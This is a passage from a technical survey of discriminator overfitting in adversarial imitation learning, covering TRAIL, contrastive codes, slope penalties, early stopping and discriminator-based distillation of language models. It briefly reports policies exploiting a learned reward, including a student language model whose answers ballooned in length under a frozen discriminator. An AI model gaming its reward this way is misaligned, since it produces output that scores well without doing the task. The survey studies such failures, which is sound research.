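Cai and colleagues found that the bottleneck beat GAIL on eight of the 15 Atari games. They suggest that it did not do better partly because its discriminator received no actions. Another possible reason is that only the discriminator's loss guides what the code keeps. If a headlamp best distinguishes the expert from the learner, the code will use its limited capacity to represent the headlamp.

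### Making the discriminator unlearn irrelevant cues

Żołna and colleagues addressed such cues directly with a method called TRAIL. They take the first ten frames of expert and learner episodes, when nobody has done anything relevant to the task, and train the discriminator not to tell them apart. If G is the usual GAIL objective, the discriminator maximises

G(all frames) − G(early frames),

but the second term applies only while its accuracy on the early frames is at least 50%. In the corridor, a discriminator that used the headlamp would pay a penalty until it stopped. The engineer doesn't have to know that the lamp is the problem.

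Another option is to use frames from a random policy run in both the expert's setting and the learner's. These worked about as well as early frames, but collecting them requires access to the expert's set-up. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) adapted TRAIL to learning from stored data without new practice. It applies the penalty when the expert's early frames score higher on average than the others, which worked similarly well.

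Żołna and colleagues compared TRAIL with a version of GAIL that differed only in lacking this penalty. Both versions stop the learner's episodes soon after it appears to succeed, so successful behaviour is rarely labelled as the learner's. In the block-lifting task where GAIL's discriminator memorised the positions of irrelevant blocks, TRAIL's discriminator scored the training demonstrations and the 25 held-out ones similarly throughout training. TRAIL's policy earned about 180 of a possible 200, against about 30 for the GAIL version.

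This comparison is unusually convincing because it changes one part of the method and measures both the overfitting and the policy. But TRAIL also relied on random distortions of the images, such as cropping and changes in brightness. Without them, its score on the same task fell to about 10, presumably because the discriminator could then memorise details of later frames, which the penalty doesn't cover.

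### Learning a code from comparisons

*Policy Contrastive Imitation Learning* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) used comparisons between states, somewhat like HashReward's pairwise term. Its encoder gives every state-action pair a code vector scaled to length 1. Training makes the codes of expert pairs more similar to each other and less similar to the learner's codes. Unlike HashReward, it does not make the learner's codes more similar to each other, because they come from many policies of varying quality.

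The reward is the cosine similarity between the learner's code and that of a randomly chosen expert pair, so it lies between −1 and 1. Huang and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated control tasks with ten demonstrations each, and compared it with versions that used another code or another reward. The alternative code, from time-contrastive networks, is trained to be similar for moments close together in time, regardless of who produced them. The alternative reward is the logit of a linear classifier trained on the code. The table gives the average return over three training runs, out of a possible 1,000.

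| Code | Reward | Finger Spin | Walker Run | Hopper Stand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert against learner | Similarity | 964 | 778 | 771 |
| Close in time | Similarity | 975 | 181 | 2 |
| Expert against learner | Classifier's logit | 3 | 19 | 1 |
| Close in time | Classifier's logit | 35 | 20 | 2 |

A good code is not enough, because the same code failed completely with a different reward. Huang and colleagues explain the failure by saying that their code is meant for measuring distances. Another possible reason is that pushing the expert's and learner's codes apart makes them so easy to classify that the classifier rejects all the learner's behaviour with similar confidence.

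They also proved that, with enough expert data, their objective is equivalent to total variation up to constant factors. They present this as support for the method, but it also means that an unrestricted encoder could memorise a few demonstrations, just as an unrestricted discriminator can. In their plots, learner states with a high true reward lie close to the expert's, which is encouraging, but the expert states plotted come from the demonstrations used for training.

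Jung, Lee and Yoon (2023), in *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning*, added training signals that need no expert labels. They trained one network to predict the code of the next state from the codes of the current state and action. They also swapped some of a state's sensor readings with those of another state and trained the encoder to give the altered state nearly the same code as the original. They trained encoders for actions in a similar way. With 100 expert state-action pairs, they reported a 39% improvement over GAIL, the best earlier adversarial method.

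| Robot | GAIL | Prediction only | Swapping only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 4,198 | 3,330 | 2,244 | 4,555 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,035 | 2,330 | 592 | 5,416 |
| Walker2d | 3,513 | 3,525 | 1,029 | 3,528 |

About 90% of the improvement comes from HalfCheetah, where GAIL's results varied widely between training runs. The gain on the other two robots together is 5%. Swapping alone did serious harm, probably because an encoder can satisfy it by giving every state nearly the same code. The prediction task prevents this by requiring the code to keep information about what happens next. The method still worked with 20 expert pairs, but its performance dropped sharply with 10.

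*An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (2022) made a broader comparison, testing common ways of learning image features with both behavioural cloning and GAIL. These methods had little effect compared with ordinary image distortions.

### Fixing the features in advance

A map chosen independently of the demonstrations can't memorise them. Using one also avoids having to learn features during unstable adversarial training, which *Visual Imitation Learning with Calibrated Contrastive Representation* (2024) describes as difficult.

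The simplest option is to choose the features by hand. Adversarial motion priors, a method for animated characters and legged robots, trains a discriminator on pairs of successive poses from motion clips. The features include joint angles, joint speeds and the positions of hands and feet relative to the body. They leave out the actions and the character's position in the world, so the policy can use the same style of movement anywhere while a separate reward specifies where it should go. Two successive poses let the discriminator judge speed. In Klask, Sohm and colleagues gave their discriminator only one moment at a time, and they propose adding a history of observations.

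Even random features can help. Żołna and colleagues tested a discriminator that received images only through a network with fixed random weights. On the task with two irrelevant blocks, this version and TRAIL were the only methods to beat behavioural cloning when both used early stopping. Random features make the block positions harder to exploit. However, TRAIL earned clearly higher rewards, and the researchers concluded that the random version could still use irrelevant cues.

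*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) learned features from random behaviour. It used 10,000 pairs of successive states, about 1% as much data as the later training, to train a function that predicts how often a policy heading for one goal will pass through another state. Part of this function turns a state into a code that reflects which places are easy to reach from it, so two points centimetres apart but on opposite sides of a wall can have very different codes.

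The method freezes this encoder and trains a Wasserstein-style discriminator on the codes of successive states. The discriminator's slope limit applies to distances between codes, so its score can change sharply across a wall but only gradually along an open path. The learner received one expert run without its actions. The table gives average scores on a scale where 100 is a reference expert's score.

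| Discriminator's input | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original states | 108 | 86 | 62 | 41 | 74 |
| Codes from random behaviour | 109 | 90 | 107 | 91 | 99 |

In two mazes, Yang and colleagues also started the learner from different positions than the expert. The version with codes kept its high score, while the version without them failed completely. This suggests that the codes improve generalisation, but the paper describes both the policy and the discriminator as working in the new space, so the reward may not account for all of the improvement.

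The benefit also did not transfer to other methods. Adding the same codes to GAIL raised its average only from 1.9 to 2.5, and adding them to an earlier Wasserstein method lowered its average from 90 to 53. Features that help one discriminator or learning algorithm may therefore not help another.

Features can also come from world models, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment changes, usually in terms of a compressed state. Several imitation methods compute their reward from that state. For example, *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) trains two predictors instead of a classifier, one on the expert's compressed states and actions and the other on the learner's. It estimates the reward by comparing both predictors with a fixed target network, somewhat like Noise-Guided Transport.

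### Frozen image features and a misleading validation score

Pretrained visual features have worked in image generation. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) trained a discriminator to separate real photographs from a generator's images. The discriminator is a single linear layer whose only input is the output of DINOv2, a large network already trained on other images. They then used the discriminator's logit as the reward to improve the generator by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. For one generator, this reduced the FID from 9.38 to 2.62.

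They proved that the ideal result is the distribution closest to the original generator whose features match the data. Anything the features don't capture therefore stays as it was in the original generator. A policy that learns from scratch has no original behaviour to preserve, so if the features don't capture speed, nothing stops it from parking. Starting from a cloned policy and penalising departures from it might give similar protection, but their experiments don't test this.

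The choice of features mattered a great deal. Training with DINOv2 features cut the distance between generated and real images, measured in DINOv2's own feature space, from 159 to 58. Training with features from InceptionV3, an older network trained to classify images, cut it only to 151. DINOv2 features also gave the better result in InceptionV3's feature space, 2.1 against 5.7, so their advantage did not come only from scoring the images with the same features used for training.

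Beltran-Velez and colleagues also trained a discriminator with the same architecture from scratch. It classified validation images with 95% accuracy but produced the worst results of the discriminators they compared. Because it was accurate on unseen images, it must have found real differences between photographs and generated images, so preventing memorisation would not have fixed this reward. Those differences were evidently poor guides to improving the images, much as a headlamp is a real but useless difference between expert and learner.

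### Which studies measured overfitting?

Most of these studies measured how well the final policy or generator performed, not how the discriminator scored new expert data.

| Study | What guided the choice of features | Test beyond ordinary performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tucker and colleagues | Reconstruction of random play | Discriminator's errors on new expert frames |
| Żołna and colleagues | Early frames | Scores on 25 held-out demonstrations |
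| Beltran-Velez and colleagues | Training on other images | Validation accuracy |
| Peng and colleagues | Discriminator's loss, within a budget | New policies in mirrored mazes |
| Yang and colleagues | Random behaviour | New starting positions |
| Cai and colleagues | Reconstruction and labels | Reward curves and plots of codes |
| Huang and colleagues | Labels | Plots of codes |
| Jung and colleagues | Prediction and swapping | None of the discriminator |

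Performance can improve for reasons other than reduced overfitting. A smoother reward is easier to learn from, and a bounded reward can stabilise training. Measurements of performance and overfitting can also disagree, as they did for Tucker and colleagues on Enduro. TRAIL improved both, perhaps because it targeted the cue that was spoiling the reward.

*NIL* (2025) treats quick overfitting as a known weakness of discriminators and replaces them with comparisons to videos from a pretrained generator. For most of the methods above, nobody has established how much of their success came from reducing overfitting. This would have been easy to test in several cases. Both Cai and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used trained networks as experts, so they could have generated as many extra expert runs as the test needed.

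## What else keeps a discriminator from overfitting?

Choosing what information to remove from a discriminator's input takes knowledge of the task. Several other remedies need less of this knowledge because they restrict the network, the planning horizon or the length of training instead of the input.

### Limiting the slope

To memorise a recording, a discriminator has to change its output sharply between the recorded points and their surroundings. The memorising discriminator in the corridor dropped its output from 0.99 to 0.01 within about a millimetre, a fall of 9.2 in its logit. If the logit could change by at most 1 per ten centimetres, and the output on the recorded runs were 0.8, a new run eight centimetres away would get an output of at least 0.64. GAIL's reward for the new run would be at least 1.03 per step, compared with 1.61 on the recordings. The logit could still fall by about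 9 near the wall, almost a metre away, so the reward there could be close to zero.

Spectral normalisation enforces such a limit everywhere. The program divides every weight matrix by its spectral norm, so no layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, and a ReLU network made of such layers has a slope of at most 1. The gradient penalty instead adds a term to the discriminator's loss:

λ·E[(‖∇D(x̃)‖ − 1)²].

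Here ‖∇D‖ is the slope of the discriminator's output with respect to its input, and x̃ is a random point on the line between an expert sample and a learner sample. The weight λ sets how strongly training pushes the slope towards 1. The penalty does not constrain the slope at points off these lines.

Both remedies act on the estimation term in Xu and colleagues' bound on how much reward GAIL loses. Limiting the slope lowers the Rademacher complexity of the discriminator class. It also lowers Δ, the limit on the outputs, because a network with a slope of at most 1 can't vary by more than the distance between its two most distant inputs. Spectral normalisation also sets the product of spectral norms in the spectral complexity to 1. It doesn't fix the other factor, because the lengths of the weight vectors in a layer of 300 neurons can still add up to anything from 1 to 300.

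Limiting the discriminator's slope increases the compatible coefficient, especially for rewards that change abruptly, such as the penalty for hitting a narrow post. If training maximises a plain difference of averages, halving the permitted slope doesn't help, because every distance halves too. The limit does matter with GAIL's logarithmic loss, because a discriminator that separates its samples perfectly could otherwise keep reducing its loss by scaling up its logit.

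Limiting the discriminator's slope gives less protection as the discriminator takes more inputs. In the Gaussian example of Arora and colleagues, a fresh sample is about 1.41 away from every recorded one, and functions with a slope of at most 1 can separate the recordings from the full distribution by at least 1.1.

Yang and E raise a different doubt about gradient penalties. Suppose a discriminator has a spike of height h and width w at each recording. Each spike has a slope of about h/w and fills a volume of about w^d, where d is the number of inputs, so the average squared slope is about h²·w^(d−2). With three or more inputs, the penalty therefore shrinks towards zero as spikes of any fixed height get thinner. Yang and E proved that, as a result, the penalised distance is infinite unless the learner reproduces the recordings exactly.

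However, they average the slope over the whole space, whereas the usual penalty samples points on lines that end at the recordings. The share of those points that land in a spike is proportional to w rather than w^d, so the penalty for a spike is proportional to h²/w and rises as the spike gets thinner. The usual penalty therefore discourages such spikes, provided that training samples enough points along the lines.

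### Should the target slope be 1 or 0?

Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, argue that 1 is the wrong target for the discriminator's slope. Once a generator matches the real data, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so its slope is 0. But a discriminator trained on finite samples can still separate the real samples from the generated ones. If it scores every real sample at least ε above every generated one, and a generated sample comes within a distance r of a real one, the slope somewhere between them is at least ε/r. As the generator improves, r shrinks and this lower bound grows without limit.

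They therefore penalise the squared slope itself, λ·E[‖∇D(x̃)‖²], along the same lines between samples. A target slope of 1 would let the output differ between two samples by as much as the distance between them. In high dimensions that distance is usually more than 1, which is enough to separate the samples completely. Penalising the slope only at the samples, as an earlier method did, doesn't help either, because a memorising discriminator can be flat at the samples and steep between them.

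Thanh-Tung and colleagues trained GANs on handwritten digits with five discriminator updates per generator update, to provoke overfitting. GANs with the zero-centred penalty produced recognisable digits after 1,000 steps, while those with either of the other two penalties, or none, had learned nothing after 10,000. In a test with two-dimensional inputs, the penalty with a target of 1 also made the discriminator smoother, as one would expect where samples lie close together. The researchers judged overfitting from the generated images and plots of the discriminator's output, not from its scores on held-out data.

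The weight λ can be too small or too large. When it is 0, the discriminator only tries to separate the samples, and as it grows without limit, the discriminator stops distinguishing anything. The choice of λ matters more in imitation because the policy starts far from the expert. The ideal discriminator is then far from flat, so pushing its slope towards 0 removes some of the reward that the policy needs.

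### Comparisons in imitation learning

In 2020, Xu and colleagues varied the penalty's weight λ in GAIL on simulated robots, with a target slope of 1. (Their discriminator is high for the learner, but reversing it doesn't change the size of the slope.) Over three training runs per setting, weights of 0.1 and 1 gave better policies than 0 or 10, which fits the trade-off in their bound. But they measured only the policies' returns, so the penalty may have helped by making the reward smoother rather than by preventing memorisation.

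In their study of more than 500,000 agents, Orsini and colleagues compared seven regularisers on ten control tasks, with 11 demonstrations per task. They drew dozens of settings at random for each agent because the best choice of one setting can depend on others. They compared the regularisers by the 95th percentile of performance, which estimates the result of the best of about 13 random configurations.

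| Regulariser | What it does | Setting that worked best overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral normalisation | Limits the slope of each layer | 1, the only value tried |
| Gradient penalty | Pushes the slope towards a target | λ = 1 |
| Dropout | Randomly disables inputs and neurons | 50% of inputs, 75% of neurons |
| Weight decay | Shrinks the weights at every update | Strength 10 |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of two examples and their labels | All blends equally likely |
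| Entropy bonus | Favours outputs near 0.5 | Weight 0.03 |
| PUGAIL | Treats the learner's data as a mixture of good and bad | 70% assumed good |

Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were only slightly worse, and all three did about equally well. This surprised the researchers because they had not seen dropout or weight decay in earlier adversarial imitation methods. On the four easiest robots, regularisation made little or no difference once the other settings were good. It helped on Humanoid and on tasks with a simulated five-fingered hand.

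Training the discriminator slowly can partly replace regularising it. Without regularisation, or with PUGAIL or the entropy bonus, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 0.000001, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. Performance depended much less on this rate with the other regularisers. The effect of a regulariser also depended on how the program scaled the observations. This is unsurprising for the slope limits, since changing the input from metres to centimetres changes the slope.

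For two of the hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, Orsini and colleagues had demonstrations from people as well as from trained policies. With human demonstrations, regularisation helped more, and smaller discriminators with lower learning rates worked better. PUGAIL did best on both tasks. On hammering, the gradient penalty worked much better with a target of 0, although 1 was slightly better in most environments. GAIL's reward also beat AIRL's with human demonstrations, the reverse of the result with demonstrations from trained policies.

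They suggest that human idiosyncrasies are easier to overfit. But a discriminator could also exploit real differences, because people could stop when they considered the task done, while the policy always had to continue for exactly 200 steps. Giving the discriminator the expert's actions worsened the results, perhaps because the policy had to move at a different speed. Scoring new human runs would have shown how much of the problem was memorisation. With only two tasks, the study can't show how general these differences are, but it casts doubt on conclusions that rest only on synthetic experts, as most in this field do.

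Mixup is a form of data augmentation, which enlarges the training set with altered copies. If the corridor is symmetrical, mirroring turns three recorded runs into six, and a discriminator can no longer rely on the side the expert happened to drift towards. The alteration must not change how good the behaviour is, so mirroring would be wrong if the expert kept right on purpose. The program must also alter the learner's data in the same way, or the discriminator can use the alteration itself as a cue. TRAIL, the method that makes a discriminator unlearn irrelevant cues, depended on image distortions of this kind.

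### Planning less far ahead

Orsini and colleagues found the discount factor γ to be one of the most important settings, with values from 0.97 to 0.99 working well on every task. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that learning with a lower γ than the task's own can reduce overfitting, especially when expert data is scarce. If γ₀ is the true discount factor, N is the number of expert pairs and rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the paper limits the loss to

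2R_max/(1−γ)²·√(log(|S||Π_γ|/(2δ))/(2N)) + R_max·(γ₀−γ)/((1−γ₀)(1−γ)).

The first term is the error from having too little data, and it grows with γ. The second is the loss from planning over too short a horizon. Π_γ is the set of policies that are optimal for at least one reward function at discount factor γ. The paper states that this set grows with γ, starting from a single policy at γ = 0.

By the paper's definition, though, the set Π_γ doesn't grow with γ. Any policy that always chooses the same action in a given state is optimal at every γ if the reward is 1 for that action and 0 for every other, so Π_γ always contains every such policy. The trade-off remains because the factor 1/(1−γ)² still grows with γ, but the explanation in terms of simpler policies does not follow. The bound is also loose. Lowering γ from a true value of 0.99 to 0.98 makes the second term 50·R_max, which is half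 of the largest possible loss.

The experiments used four grid worlds with a true discount factor of 0.99 and counted the states in which the learner's action differed from the expert's. The best γ was below 0.99 for every amount of data. It was high with the least data, fell sharply as data increased, and then rose again. With very few recordings, looking far ahead helps the learner work out how to act in states it never saw. Neither of the two methods tested has a discriminator, so these results don't show that a shorter horizon would keep one from memorising.

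### Stopping in time

The low learning rates in the study by Orsini and colleagues suggest that a discriminator may overfit less simply because it has learned less. Yang and E's analysis of GANs makes this precise for a simplified learner, whose distance from the true distribution after training for a time t is at most

A/√t + B·t/√n.

The first term is the error of a learner trained on unlimited data, and it shrinks with training. The second is the largest effect that sampling error from n samples can have had by time t. The terms balance when t is proportional to n^(1/3). The error is then proportional to n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data. This rate assumes that the discriminator is always at its best response to the learner. If the discriminator and learner train at similar speeds, the second term grows as t^(3/2), the best stopping time is proportional to n^(1/4), and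 halving the error takes 256 times as much data.

The exponents don't depend on the number of inputs, but the constants can still make the bound large. Suppose there are three inputs between 0 and 1, and A takes the value it has when the starting distribution is at a distance of 1 from the true one, by the theorem's measure. With 1,000 independent samples and 95% confidence, the best possible bound is about 2.3, which is more than the largest distance between any two points in the cube, about 1.73. With a million samples, the bound is 0.71.

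The theorem also needs strong assumptions. It assumes the learner is a probability density that training can reshape freely, whereas a policy can only visit what its environment allows. The discriminator has one hidden layer with random weights, and training changes only the output weights. The difference between the starting density and the true one must be smooth enough for such a network to represent it.

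The learner eventually memorises the recordings because these discriminators can detect any difference between two distributions, so training settles only when the learner's distribution equals the empirical one. We can split the difference between the two into components, each of which shrinks as e^(−κt) at its own rate κ. The learner matches broad features first, such as how often the expert passes on the left, because their components have high rates. It reproduces the exact positions of the recorded points last, because those components have very low rates.

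Yang and E also show that a discriminator approaches the best 1-Lipschitz function very slowly. With many inputs, the time this takes grows almost in proportion to the number of samples. This supports the earlier observation that training may never reach the functions responsible for the worst-case error.

The best stopping time depends on the unknown true distribution, so an engineer would have to look for it with held-out runs. This stopping time also applies to the discriminator and the policy together. Stopping only the discriminator would keep it from memorising more, but the policy could then exploit it, as the cart did by parking on the centre line.

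### Discriminators that reward language models

Language models provide a direct test of what happens when only the discriminator stops training. The prompt serves as the state and the answer as the action. The demonstrations are answers from people or a stronger model, and there may be 200,000 of them rather than ten.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, which starts from an integral probability metric. In each round, a function f should score the demonstrated answers y as far as possible above the current model's answers y′:

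maximise E[f(x,y) − f(x,y′)].

With no limit on f, this difference t could grow without bound, so SPIN instead minimises its logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−t)). SPIN therefore does not compute an integral probability metric, although it was motivated by one.

SPIN computes its discriminator score from the policy's own probabilities, without a separate network. The score is f(x,y) = λ·ln(p_new(y|x)/p_old(y|x)), where p_old is the model from the previous round and p_new is the one in training. An answer scores highly if it is more probable under the new model than under the old one. The best policy for this score that stays close to the old model is exactly p_new, so training the discriminator also trains the policy. If the model class is rich enough and λ is 1, a single round leads to the distribution of the demonstrations. On a finite dataset, a model with that distribution only repeats the recorded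 answers, so the incentive to memorise is the same as in GAIL.

The experiments started from a seven-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on the same collection of dialogues, and used 50,000 prompts from that collection. The paper calls the demonstrations human data, but the dialogues came from OpenAI's models. Four rounds raised the model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2. When the first round was extended with the same generated answers, most of the improvement came in the first two epochs, and the average then levelled off below the second round's score. It did not fall, so there was no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. The second round also had twice as many generated answers, which may explain part of its advantage. The benchmarks measure only the model's answers, so they do not show whether its score f also favours demonstrations outside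 the training data.

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduce GAD, which uses a separate discriminator to train a small model, the student, on answers from a larger one, the teacher. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student that outputs a single score for an answer. Its loss depends only on how far the teacher's answer scores above the student's answer to the same prompt, so raising the scores of both answers equally doesn't reduce the loss. The student answers each prompt eight times and learns to produce the answers that score best.

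The teacher was GPT-5-Chat. The table shows results for a student with 14 billion parameters on new prompts from the training source and on prompts from another dataset, Dolly. GPT-4o judged each answer against a reference answer of its own, and a score of 50 means the two were equally good. Lengths are in tokens.

| Answers from | Score | Length | Score on Dolly | Length on Dolly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
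| Teacher | 51.7 | 329 | 49.8 | 149 |
| Student before training | 50.0 | 322 | 49.1 | 202 |
| Student trained to copy answers | 50.6 | 319 | 48.2 | 151 |
| Student trained with GAD | 52.1 | 439 | 50.4 | 263 |

Ye and colleagues also compared a discriminator that kept training with a fixed one. For the fixed one, they first trained a student to copy the teacher, trained a discriminator on that student's answers for two epochs, and then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student's answers had grown to as many as 1,300 tokens and no longer resembled the teacher's. They saw no such collapse over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept training.

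This failure seems to come from freezing the discriminator rather than from memorisation. The discriminator had learned to recognise the weaknesses of one student, which did not include very long answers. It could have failed in this way even if it scored new answers from the teacher correctly. It may also have memorised the teacher's answers during its two epochs, but only a held-out test could show whether it did. The report of the experiments includes no such test, although the researchers had the teacher's answers to 500 test prompts and only needed to score them.

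The updated discriminator did not completely remove the drift in length either. GAD's answers are a third longer than the teacher's on the main test and 77% longer on Dolly. GPT-4o's instructions told it to consider the level of detail, so length may explain some of the gain, although human judges also preferred GAD's answers in most comparisons. Ye and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with an acceptable length, so any more serious drift would not appear in the table.

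Increasing the discriminator from three to seven billion parameters lowered the score of a three-billion-parameter student from 48.9 to 47.8. The larger discriminator memorising more could explain the drop, but Ye and colleagues attribute it to an imbalance between the discriminator and the student. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

A discriminator that is constantly updated on only the latest student's answers can lose its ability to detect mistakes that earlier versions of the student made, and the student can then repeat them. To address this, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, replace half of each discriminator batch with older comparisons from a pool of 4,096. The student still learns only from fresh answers.

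The discriminator's ideal score for an answer is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the teacher divided by its probability in the student data, plus a constant that depends on the prompt. Suppose there are two kinds of answer, and the teacher gives the first kind 80% of the time while the latest student gives it 20% of the time. If the student data comes only from the latest student, the first kind scores 2.77 higher than the second. If half the data comes instead from a pool of students that gave the first kind half the time, the advantage falls to 2.01, so a sudden change in the student affects the reward less. With only two kinds of answer, the smaller advantage would not affect training, because the algorithm rescales the rewards for each prompt. With more kinds, adding the pool can change the relative spacing of the rewards or even their order.

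Students trained with the pool scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than those trained with GAD, averaged over four sets of prompts, for each of two student models and three automatic judges. In one training run, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh answers fell below 50% once instead of six times. Below 50%, it ranks the student's answer above the teacher's more than half the time, so its reward may push the student in the wrong direction. Orsini and colleagues also found that adversarial imitation on robots works best when it uses as many of the learner's past transitions as possible.

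The pool adds variety only to the student's answers. The teacher's answers stay the same throughout training, so the discriminator can still memorise them. Ma and colleagues' accuracy measure does not separate the teacher answers that the discriminator was trained on from new ones.

The same imbalance arises when the method is applied to robots again. *TAD* (2026) trains a robot policy with a discriminator and a fixed bank of a teacher's trajectories. The policy first learns from a different set of demonstrations, so it may behave very differently from the teacher when adversarial training begins. A discriminator that easily separates the policy's trajectories from the teacher's at that stage has not necessarily memorised the bank.
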